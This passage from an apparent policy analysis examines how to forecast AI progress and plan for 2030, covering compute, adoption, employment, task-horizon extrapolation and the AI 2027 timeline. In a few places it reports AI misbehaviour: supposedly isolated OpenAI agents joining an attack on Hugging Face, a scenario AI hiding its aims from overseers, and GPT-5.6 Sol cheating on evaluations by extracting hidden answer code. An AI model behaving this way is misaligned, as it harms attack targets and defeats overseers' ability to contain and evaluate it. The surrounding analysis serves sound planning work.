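A team can use probability forecasts for nearer dates and scenarios for later ones. For example, the Government Office for Science could leave its five scenarios for 2030 without probabilities. Its Slow Burn scenario includes a correction in the AI market, so it could still ask forecasters how likely one is by the end of 2028. It could then score their forecasts more than a year before the scenarios' target year.

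## Which outcomes are stable enough to plan around

Teams making forecasts or scenarios have to choose which outcome variables to describe. Claims about outcomes generally last longer than claims about models, but how long they last depends heavily on the variable. A variable can be stable in three senses, and few variables are stable in all of them.

A variable has a stable meaning if planners would interpret the same value in the same way years from now. For example, an unemployment rate of 8% will probably mean much the same in 2032 as it does today. A variable has a stable measure if somebody can keep collecting the figures in the same way, so that they form a single series. Its course is predictable if forecasters can roughly estimate its value in the target year.

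Unemployment has kept its meaning, and statistical offices have measured it in much the same way for decades, but hardly any forecaster in 2018 would have predicted the jump in spring 2020. An old AI benchmark can have the opposite problem. AI could effectively solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by the spring of 2024, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026). The score no longer means much, although anyone can still run the test and easily predict that next year's best model will get almost everything right.

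People's ability to stop or correct AI systems will matter at least as much in 2032 as it does now, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

A forecast that somebody will score later needs an outcome with a stable measure, and it is much more useful if the outcome follows a predictable course. Scenarios don't need predictable outcomes, since planners write scenarios for the factors they can't predict. But the outcomes do need a stable meaning, because a description of 2030 is no help if readers in 2030 no longer care about what it describes.

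### Good signals are often the wrong outcomes

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people commonly use to judge how soon AGI might arrive. They give high ratings to growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. Scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as developers train them with more computation and data, get a medium rating. Specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic impact get low ratings.

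These ratings measure consistency and independence, not accuracy. The independence is debatable because companies spend much of the capital on computing power, so two of the three high ratings partly measure the same thing. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies investing the most often make the boldest claims about AGI, and that some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind a rival.

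Governments rarely need to know how much computing power exists. A labour ministry, for example, needs to know about jobs. To predict employment from computing power, it has to estimate how capable AI will be, how widely firms will use it, and how that use will affect employment. Each of these estimates adds uncertainty to the forecast.

Some evidence in the same report shows how unreliable these steps are. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about today's AI, but the gap between the developers' beliefs and their results is a reason for caution about surveys that ask workers how much AI helps them. In another experiment, management consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within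 its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them.

Planning only around the variables that are easy to forecast would be a mistake. A ministry that knew the world's computing power in 2030 to the nearest percent still wouldn't know how many retraining places to fund. It can forecast computing power and use scenarios to explore employment.

### Computing power and electricity

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit stays the same from year to year, but the total is getting harder to track because companies rarely publish it. The table behind Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis of open-weight models has no training compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 are labeled speculative.

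If those two figures are roughly right, Grok 4 took between seven and eight times as much computation as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index (150 to 147). More computation helps, but a planner can't infer a model's ability from it.

Training compute also explains less of a model's capability than it used to. According to the Government Office for Science, most progress until mid-2024 came from using more data and computation in the main phase of training. Since then, larger gains have come from further training after that phase and from models that "think" before they answer. This "thinking" happens while people use the model, so training compute doesn't include it.

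The computation used to train leading models has grown at an unusually regular pace. According to Sarma and colleagues, it has increased four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Compounded over four years, those rates still give a wide range, from 256 to 1,296 times as much computation.

Electricity use is easier to observe because utilities meter it, although they don't meter AI separately from a data centre's other work. In *Electricity 2024*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected data centres, AI and cryptocurrency to use between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours (TWh) worldwide in 2026. A year later, in *Energy and AI* (2025), it estimated that data centres had used about 415 TWh in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030.

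Steady growth between those two figures would give about 550 TWh in 2026, below the entire earlier range. But that range included cryptocurrency, which used about 110 TWh in 2022. Adding that amount gives roughly 650 TWh, near the bottom of the range. So the agency's outlook became more cautious, but by less than it appears without this adjustment. Anyone comparing the two reports has to check what each one counted.

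Uncertainty about data centre electricity use grows quickly with the horizon. For 2035, the IEA's 2025 report has a low case of about 700 TWh and a high case of about 1,700 TWh. That is a wide range for a government planning power lines, but it at least gives planners electricity demand figures to design for.

### Spending and prices

Capital spending figures are among the most reliable AI statistics, because companies publish them every quarter and auditors check the annual accounts. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

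Companies' own spending plans have been a worse guide. Sarma and colleagues cite early reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would invest more than $300 billion in 2025. The four spent about $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). If they spend the $725 billion planned for 2026, their spending will rise 77% in a year.

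A rising trend can also stop. Open Frontier and Slow Burn both include a market correction in 2028. The Government Office for Science thinks a crash would be milder than in 2008 because companies pay for much of the investment out of their profits, but even a mild crash would make a spending forecast for 2030 wrong. Because chip prices change, twice the spending also doesn't necessarily buy twice the computing power.

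Another candidate is the price of a fixed AI capability, such as answering science questions as well as GPT-4 did. Because the level of quality doesn't change, prices can be compared over time even as models are replaced. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found declines of between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. A planner can be fairly confident that today's abilities will be cheaper in 2028, but that range is too wide to use for a budget.

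Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. A security official could use this in planning as a rough estimate of how long an ability takes to spread from a company's data centre to people's homes.

Prices might not keep falling as they have. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and a shortage could push prices up. The price of a fixed level of quality also stops being a useful measure once nobody wants that level. An office that paid for GPT-4 in 2023 has probably moved to a better model, so its AI bill may have gone up even though GPT-4's abilities now cost far less.

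Employment depends more on the price of AI relative to a worker's wage than on either alone. The UK scenarios with high adoption assume that using AI for a job becomes significantly cheaper than hiring somebody to do it. Planners could track this ratio for a few common tasks, such as processing an invoice or answering a customer complaint.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. Companies keep the weights of closed models to themselves. The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed one matters to security officials because it is how long they have before a new ability is beyond any company's control.

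In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its capabilities index. By May 2026, its estimate was four months and 8 points. The lag changed little over this period, even though the leading model changed several times.

One extra point is weak evidence that the gap is growing. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch's May table, scores 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Errors that affect all models alike cancel out in a comparison, but the interval is much wider than one point.

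The lag also depends on the test. It was about seven months on a benchmark of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to analyses from September and October 2026 on Epoch AI's page. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single number because this hides which abilities the models have. He seems to be right, at least for security. An official who assumed the general figure of four months would prepare too early for cyberattacks, which is the safer mistake, but the lag for some other ability could as easily be shorter than four months, and the official would then prepare too late.

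Whether a lag matters also depends on the decision. The Government Office for Science considers three months relevant to the race between AI developers but "almost nothing" for adoption by society. A company that takes two years to change its accounting system will hardly notice whether the free model is three or seven months behind.

### What people still do better than AI

The UK government describes AI in 2030 mainly by comparing it with people, and the OECD does the same across nine abilities. The OECD argues that benchmark scores alone mean little to non-experts, and that even researchers can't easily tell from them what AI can do in real situations. People change slowly, so "as good as a competent assistant" should still be easy to understand in 2030, when most of today's benchmarks will be forgotten.

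AI's abilities are hard to measure against people's. On the OECD's scales, AI reaches level 3 for language and level 2 for social interaction, but adequate tests are often missing for the higher levels, where an exercise about 2030 most needs them. Sarma and colleagues add that researchers who do compare AI with people often choose and test the human participants without enough rigour.

It also matters which people AI is compared with. Matching most people, as AI does in the UK's middle scenarios, is a much lower bar than outperforming experts. An AI can write contracts better than the average adult without being a threat to lawyers. Counting the areas where AI beats people can also mislead, because an AI that does so in 80% of them may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%.

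Even a clear result doesn't show who will do the work. The UK report discusses where people keep a comparative advantage, an idea from economics that is easy to confuse with being better at something. Suppose an AI system can check ten contracts or write two care plans in an hour, and a person can check one contract or write one care plan. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five contract checks for each care plan it writes, while the person gives up only one. If the system has no hours to spare, it makes sense for it to check contracts while people write care plans.

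Comparative advantage protects people's wages only while AI is scarce. If anyone can run as many copies as they like for pennies, a person's comparative advantage won't earn them a decent wage. In Augmented Growth, a shortage of computing power is one of the reasons people stay involved in most tasks. So a scenario about jobs needs to cover the supply and price of AI as well as its abilities.

### How many firms use AI

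The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about whether they use AI, and for a while this was one of the best long series on adoption. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. Then it broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and about 18% said yes.

A chart that joins the figures from before and after the question changed shows AI adoption nearly doubling within weeks, but most of the jump probably came from the new wording. If a scenario written under the old question included "30% of US firms use AI by 2030", the jump would have brought measured adoption 8 percentage points closer to that threshold.

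The new question is arguably better because it counts a firm that uses AI for all its bookkeeping as an AI user, but planners need to treat its results as a new series. On the new wording, adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That rate of half a percentage point a month is a reasonable basis for forecasting adoption next year but a poor one for 2030.

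The share of firms that use AI doesn't measure how much of the economy uses it. The Government Office for Science reports that around one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, but fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. If all firms were the same size, about 8% of employees would be using AI at work. The real share could be quite different because large firms adopt AI more often.

The share of firms using AI will become less useful to planners as it rises. Once nearly every firm uses AI for something, a shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot will count the same as an insurer that settles claims without any staff. The UK scenarios address this by treating how much autonomy people give AI as part of adoption. The degree of autonomy will still distinguish between firms in 2030, but no statistical office has a long data series on it.

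### Employment in exposed jobs

Payroll records make employment easy to count. What economists dispute is how much of a change AI caused.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford report in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. They don't find that AI has displaced workers in general. An earlier study of Denmark, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. That may have been too early for effects to appear, or Danish employers may behave differently.

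The timing of the American decline allows for explanations other than AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the US central bank was raising interest rates quickly and technology companies were beginning to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Software development is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, but it would probably have lost junior jobs even without it. In their first study, in 2025, the Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of any shock that hits everyone in a firm equally. But a firm short of money may well stop hiring juniors first, which would look much like an effect of AI.

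How much the dispute matters depends on the policy. A ministry that pays unemployment benefits to young people needs to know how many are out of work, whatever the cause. If it wants to retrain junior programmers for other work, it needs to know whether their jobs will come back when interest rates fall.

Junior employment is also hard to use for telling scenarios apart, because the mildest and most extreme UK scenarios both begin with fewer jobs for young people. In Slow Burn, the mildest, AI mainly replaces the most junior workers or leads firms to hire fewer of them. In Take-Off, the most extreme, entry-level recruitment has collapsed in many sectors. A fall in employment among experienced staff would distinguish the two much better.

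The meaning of "exposed" can also change. Researchers classify jobs by what they think AI can do, so a list from 2023 will leave out work that AI learned to do later. Keeping the old list makes the data consistent but the set of jobs increasingly outdated, while updating it means later figures can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A planner can avoid the choice by tracking fixed occupations, such as accountants, and deciding separately how exposed they are.

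### Control over AI systems

Loss of control is probably the outcome with the highest stakes, and it has the weakest data. Nobody agrees on how to count incidents, which would be an obvious measure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. A forecaster could count this as one incident or as 700.

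Incident counts also depend on companies noticing incidents and disclosing them. More reported incidents could mean worse control or better monitoring. In Take-Off, the leading AI system hides its aims, its incidents look isolated, and the fixes appear to work. An incident count in that world would look reassuring until it was too late to be useful.

It seems better for scenarios to describe control by who can do what. For example, a scenario could state whether AI runs parts of the power grid without human approval, whether the operator can switch it off without interrupting the electricity supply, and whether anyone has tested this in the past year. Inspectors could check all three in 2030. These checks would not prove that an AI system had no hidden aims, but officials would at least know what they could still do about it.

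| Outcome variable | Recent figure | Meaning | Measure | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Four- to sixfold growth a year since 2010 | Leaves out computation used to answer | Mostly estimates, and getting worse | Regular so far |
| Data-centre electricity | 415 TWh in 2024, with 945 expected in 2030 | Stable | Good, but AI's part is an estimate | Upward, amount uncertain |
| Capital spending | About $410 billion in 2025 by four companies | Fairly stable | Very good | Regular so far, but a crash could end it |
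| Price of a fixed capability | Falling 9- to 900-fold a year | Stable until nobody wants that capability | Good while the test works | Downward, speed very uncertain |
| Open-weight lag | 4 months overall, 6 to 7 in cybersecurity | Depends on how fast AI improves | Depends on the test | Steady for about a year, little evidence beyond that |
| AI's ability relative to people | OECD level 3 for language, 2 for social interaction | Stable if the comparison group is fixed | Weak at higher levels | Upward, speed disputed |
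| Firm adoption | 22% of US firms, about a quarter of UK firms | Weakens as the share rises | US series broke in November 2025 | Upward for the next year or so |
| Employment in exposed jobs | 19% gap for young US workers | "Exposed" changes as AI improves | Good for jobs, disputed for AI's effect | Poor |
| Control over AI systems | No agreed figure | Stable | Poor | Poor |

### Do relative measures last longer?

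Several of these variables are comparisons. The open-weight lag compares two groups of models, adoption is a share of all firms, and human advantage compares AI with people. Comparisons like these often stay accurate for longer than absolute levels do. For example, "open-weight models are a few months behind" has been accurate since at least October 2025, but "the best open-weight model scores 152" was out of date within months.

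But a comparison can change because of either side of it. The lag in months is roughly:

> lag = gap in ability ÷ speed of progress

If open-weight models trail by 8 points and progress is 2 points a month, the lag is four months. If progress doubles to 4 points a month and the gap stays the same, the lag falls to two months. Open-weight models would then seem to be catching up, although the gap in ability had not changed. The Government Office for Science similarly notes that when progress is slow, even a six-month lag means a fairly small difference in what the models can do.

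A small global share can hide the amount that matters to a planner. The IEA estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and will use a little under 3% in 2030. A grid operator with three new data centres in one county needs to know the load in megawatts, which can't be worked out from the global share.

Comparisons with people also change over time, because people use AI. If every radiologist works with an AI assistant in 2030, "better than a radiologist" could mean better than the radiologist alone or better than the pair. These standards are very different, so a scenario written in 2026 should specify which one applies.

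Relative measures are least suitable for danger, which depends on what a model can do rather than on who is ahead. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. It could do this despite being six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity at the time.

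### Choosing the variables

A team can put each candidate through a few questions before it starts writing:

- Would the decision change if the variable turned out high instead of low? If not, leave it out, however good the data are.
- Would it still matter if a completely different kind of AI replaced today's? Training compute might not, but youth unemployment would.
- Who will publish the figure in the target year, and what exactly will they count? Copy the current wording of the question into the exercise, so that readers notice if it changes.
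- Can anyone forecast it? If so, ask for a probability or a range. If not, give it different values in different scenarios.
- If it is a share, a lag or a comparison with people, which absolute figure should stand next to it?

Four to six variables are probably enough for a scenario set. If each variable has two possible outcomes and the team checks every outcome against those of the other variables, as the UK team did in 2023, five variables take 40 comparisons, six take 60 and nine take 144. Readers also have to keep all the variables in mind. The UK's five uncertainties from 2023 had changed little by 2026, when there were six, which suggests that a short list of broad variables can last, even if the values need updating.

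A labour ministry might track the cost of AI relative to wages for a few common tasks, how much autonomy firms give AI, employment of experienced staff in ten fixed occupations, and total youth unemployment. It could also track capital spending by the largest AI companies. This has little to do with the ministry's own work, but the figures come out every quarter, and a sudden drop would be an early sign that the world was heading towards the Slow Burn scenario.

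## Ending at a date, at a capability milestone, or at several points

Once the labour ministry has chosen its variables, it has to decide whether to describe them in a fixed year, at a capability milestone, or at several points. Describing them at several points takes more work but suits decisions whose effects arrive at different times.

### Dates

Budgets and laws need dates because a finance ministry approves money for particular years and a company has to know the day a new duty starts. In 2025, the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI start once technical standards and other support were ready, or on fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. The law that passed dropped the readiness condition and kept the fixed dates.

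People can also agree on when a date has arrived, so a forecast that jobs will disappear by 2030 can be checked in 2031. If the forecast instead says that jobs will disappear "once AI reaches human level", the forecaster can keep saying for decades that AI hasn't reached that level yet.

The drawback of ending at a fixed date is that all the uncertainty about AI's speed has to appear as different descriptions of that one year. The UK's scenarios for 2030 range from Slow Burn to Take-Off. Take-Off describes what the most capable AI might do by 2030, but no scenario has that AI arriving in 2034, after officials have had four more years to prepare.

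### Milestones

A scenario that ends at a capability milestone doesn't depend on getting the date right. One such milestone is the AI Futures Project's "automated coder", AI that a leading company would give up all its software engineers to keep. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, has changed his dates several times. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes him as saying in November 2026 that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would happen in 2027 "after all". A government plan for who may use an automated coder, and under what security, would still have applied after each of these changes.

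It is harder to tell whether a capability milestone has been reached than whether a date has passed. An automated coder, for example, would have to be worth all of a company's software engineers. No company is likely to face an actual choice between the two, so the evidence has to come from asking people what they would choose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports a survey that comes close to asking this. The median researcher said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers, but if OpenAI repeated the question every few months, outsiders could see whether the figure was approaching 100%.

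They would still rely on OpenAI to publish it. Researchers from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A government that ends its plan at a milestone inside a company needs some right to find out when the company reaches it.

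Milestones also become harder to pinpoint as they get closer. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but on the way up they can't say at which step they entered it. He thinks the concept is still useful for planning, which seems right, but a law or a budget needs a clearly defined starting point.

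Ord also points out that the later transformative AI arrives, the less the world will resemble today's. If it came in 2028, the US would probably have the same president, and the same companies would lead the field. By 2035, a crash might have bankrupted some of those companies, unemployment might be in double digits, and China might make its own advanced chips. A plan to retrain workers in response to the same AI would look quite different in 2028 than in 2035, so a scenario that ends at a milestone still needs at least a rough date.

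### Carrying a task horizon forward to 2030

When a milestone lies on a scale that researchers already measure, planners can use the same trend to estimate either how capable AI will be at a given date or when it will pass the milestone. The two estimates differ greatly in quality.

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% task horizon at "at least 16 hours". If the task horizon keeps doubling every d months, then after t months it will be:

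> task horizon = 16 hours × 2^(t/d)

December 2030 is 57 months after March 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, while more recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

- Doubling every four months gives 14.25 doublings, and 16 × 2^14.25 is about 310,000 hours.
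- Doubling every seven months gives 8.14 doublings, and 16 × 2^8.14 is about 4,500 hours.

At 2,000 working hours a year, a 4,500-hour project would take one person a little over two years. The higher figure would take about 155 years, or roughly four careers. That nearly seventyfold range is too wide for a ministry to plan around.

Suppose the ministry asks instead when the task horizon will pass one working month, or 167 hours:

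> months until the threshold = d × log₂(167 ÷ 16) = d × 3.38

That is about 14 months at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one, so AI would pass the threshold in May 2027 or March 2028, both well before 2030.

The date is more certain because the threshold is only 3.38 doublings away. An error in the doubling time counts 3.38 times, whereas in the calculation for 2030 it changes the exponent. More distant thresholds have less certain dates:

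| 50% task horizon | Doublings needed from 16 hours | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | August 2029 | March 2032 |

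AI would fail to reach the one-month threshold by the end of 2030 only if the doubling time averaged about 17 months or longer, but an average of a little over eight months would be enough for it to miss the one-year threshold. An exercise about 2030 could reasonably assume that AI has passed the one-month threshold in every scenario and let the scenarios differ on whether it has passed the ten-year threshold.

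### How wrong the calculation could be

The starting value is poorly measured. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the true dates may be earlier. If the real figure were 32 hours, AI would pass every threshold one doubling time sooner. Even if Mythos started at 5.3 hours, the bottom of the range for the older Opus 4.6, the one-month threshold would move to late 2027 or early 2029, still before 2030.

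METR (2026) says its task horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

For a while METR partly worked around these problems. Its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 used five separate tasks for capability tests (METR, 2026). On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the exponential trend continues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

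*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and come from a different set of tasks than the 16-hour figure. Still, OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, which is within the table's range for a one-week task horizon and closer to the date given by the faster rate.

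Restarting the calculation from 40 hours in September, with a doubling every 3.6 months, moves the one-month threshold forward by only a few weeks, to April 2027. But the forecast for December 2030 rises from 310,000 hours to about 740,000. A planner who had used the threshold would barely need to change the exercise, but one who had used the December 2030 level would have to more than double that figure.

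The trend could also change. AI may already be speeding up its own development at Anthropic, where METR found that models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. The finding concerns well-defined tasks and relies partly on Anthropic's own index of test results, so it can't be converted directly into a doubling time. If the doubling time did shorten, AI would pass the one-month threshold even sooner.

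A slowdown is harder to predict. METR fits an exponential curve because it has found no sign of slowing. It doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings, so the data can't show in advance where growth will level off. But if Astra's task horizon is about 40 hours, only two more doublings are needed, and progress would have to stall very soon to prevent them.

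### The UK's trajectories for 2030

In the UK trajectory where progress continues, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, including some that take a month or longer. If the trends above hold, AI will be able to do month-long software tasks in 2027 or 2028, so the trajectory might look two years too cautious.

The Government Office for Science replies that METR's data are one of many sources and cover structured work with checkable results, and that its own scenarios are "not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark". This is a good reply, because METR itself expects task horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

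In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks in the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They therefore probably succeeded half the time on tasks of two or three hours, compared with tasks of about a week in METR's tests. Success also varied by type of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

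Starting from two hours in October 2026, AI would need 6.4 doublings to reach a working month, which would take until late 2028 at the faster rate and mid-2030 at the slower one. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work from 2029, so the UK's date looks much more reasonable on this measure.

This assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete grows as fast in real work as on METR's tests, which is uncertain. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long in October. This suggests that the length of tasks they can complete at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months. But Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress is much slower at an 80% success rate. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes that reliably at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16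 minutes at OpenAI. Even with the same doubling times, AI starting from 16 minutes would reach tasks that take a working month in late 2029 or early 2032.

The forecast that AI will be able to do month-long tasks by 2030 is fairly safe for software tasks with checkable results at a 50% success rate, but quite uncertain for ordinary work at 80%. A milestone therefore needs to specify both the kind of work and the success rate.

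The software version wouldn't distinguish the UK's trajectories either. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, by which time AI would already have passed the one-month threshold at either rate. AI in that scenario writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended tasks, so a milestone for open-ended work would separate the scenarios better. For example, in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. If AI regularly produced tests that the staff wanted to use, that would be evidence against Slow Burn.

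### Planning for a wide spread of dates

Ord argues that planners should have broad timelines for transformative AI, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree about when it will arrive, and he thinks it unreasonable to give most of them almost no chance of being right. Many of them are also very unsure. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

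He divides an earlier forecast of Kokotajlo's by US presidential term to show what a single date would leave out. The forecast implied a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

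Kokotajlo has moved to earlier dates since then, and new evidence can be a good reason to narrow the range of dates. But METR's findings at Anthropic don't justify settling on one year, because they vary widely and much of the evidence is secret. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback for a later arrival.

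Ord wants governments to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because they will be least prepared for it. He also defends slow projects, such as writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book still has about 80% of the expected value it would have without that risk.

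That calculation treats a book that comes too late as worthless, an assumption that may not hold for public policy. The health ministry's first extra GPs would qualify in 2038, Ord's median year for transformative AI, so his forecast implies about an even chance that it arrives before they qualify. Patients might still need them if it does. To estimate the value of the extra places, the ministry has to describe general practice both with and without transformative AI.

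### Arrival time as one of the uncertainties

The research group Convergence Analysis treats the time until transformative AI as one parameter among several. In one example, it takes three cases from the economist Anton Korinek: AGI in about five years, AGI in about twenty, and business as usual. Combining these with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe gives nine scenarios.

The combination of when AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe can matter more than the arrival time alone. If safety is easy, five years may be enough to prepare, and early arrival could even be welcome, but if it is hard, the fifteen extra years could prevent a disaster.

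Varying the arrival time gives a team more scenarios to sort through. Adding three arrival times to the UK team's 32 combinations from 2023 would have given 96. Many of these would have been contradictory, since the team already had an uncertainty for how capable AI would be in 2030. For example, AI can't outperform experts at nearly everything in 2030 if transformative AI is still twenty years away. A team should therefore fix either the year or the capability and vary the other.

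### Choosing several points

The health ministry could use three end points for its decision about student places. It could keep 2030, so that it can compare its work with the national scenarios, and add 2038, when the first extra GPs qualify. The third could be a milestone, such as AI handling most routine GP consultations without a doctor. The ministry could describe one case where this happens in 2029 and another where it happens in 2036.

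If AI reaches the milestone in 2029, the first extra students will be about a year into their degrees, and the ministry can still change what they learn. By 2036, those who chose general practice will be partway through specialist training, and retraining them will cost more. The ministry would learn less from a scenario that gave the same milestone no date, or from one that described only 2038.

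Each extra point requires another description of every scenario, though. Five scenarios at three points make fifteen descriptions, and few officials will read that many closely. The ministry could describe all five scenarios as of 2030 and extend to 2038 only the two that would most change the number of student places, probably Slow Burn and Transformation Economy.

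## When a short, model-by-model timeline is the better choice

Two groups of planners may be better off with a timeline that moves from one model to the next. The first group doesn't need a description of 2030 or later. A company that has just trained a new model, for example, has to decide within weeks whether to release it. The second group does care about 2030 but worries that the most important change will come earlier, perhaps in 2027.

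### How *AI 2027* works

The best-known timeline of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a takeaway but often bungle the job. Late that year, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research, and then uses each generation of models to build the next. As progress speeds up, the timeline's steps shorten from several months each in 2025 and 2026 to single months in 2027. During 2027, AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding and then becomes better at AI research than the company's human researchers. The story then splits into two endings in October, before superintelligence arrives.

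Cancelling a real product can't make a timeline of invented models moot, as it would a forecast about Gemini 3.5 Pro. Readers can still check the timeline's claims, because each is about what one model can do by a certain date.

Kokotajlo had tried this before, in 2021, with *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he had meant to continue up to AGI but ended at 2026. One of his later co-authors writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years since. A co-author is not an independent judge, but the Centre for Future Generations, which preferred a set of scenarios, also drew on the 2021 story when deciding what to track, such as access to computing power.

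The AI Futures Project writes down a detailed scenario, waits, and then checks whether events are still roughly following it. If they are, the team estimates how much faster or slower they are moving than expected and shifts the remaining dates. A set of scenarios for 2030 gives planners much less to check before then.

Writing month by month also exposes gaps in an argument. A scenario for 2030 can state that AI outperforms experts without explaining how that came about, but a dated story has to cover which model came before, what it was used for and who tried to stop it. Readers can then attack a particular step. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from Redwood Research, examines a prediction that lacked these steps. Its author credits Anthropic for making the prediction but wishes the company had added intermediate ones. He had to work out for himself what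 the years up to 2027 would need to look like, and concluded that the prediction was unlikely to come true.

A dated story can also become a tabletop game. Wargames helped the team write *AI 2027*, and other groups can start a game from any of its chapters. One player might run OpenBrain, another advise the US president and a third lead DeepCent, in the month when OpenBrain's newest model has just taken over most of the coding. In the 2024 wargames, players' own assumptions about AGI caused variation, and a shared chapter removes much of it by giving everyone the same model and date. If several groups play the same month and none of them protects the model from theft, officials have found a weakness to fix, even if the date is wrong. But the players may behave quite differently from real ministers and executives.

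### How the authors graded it

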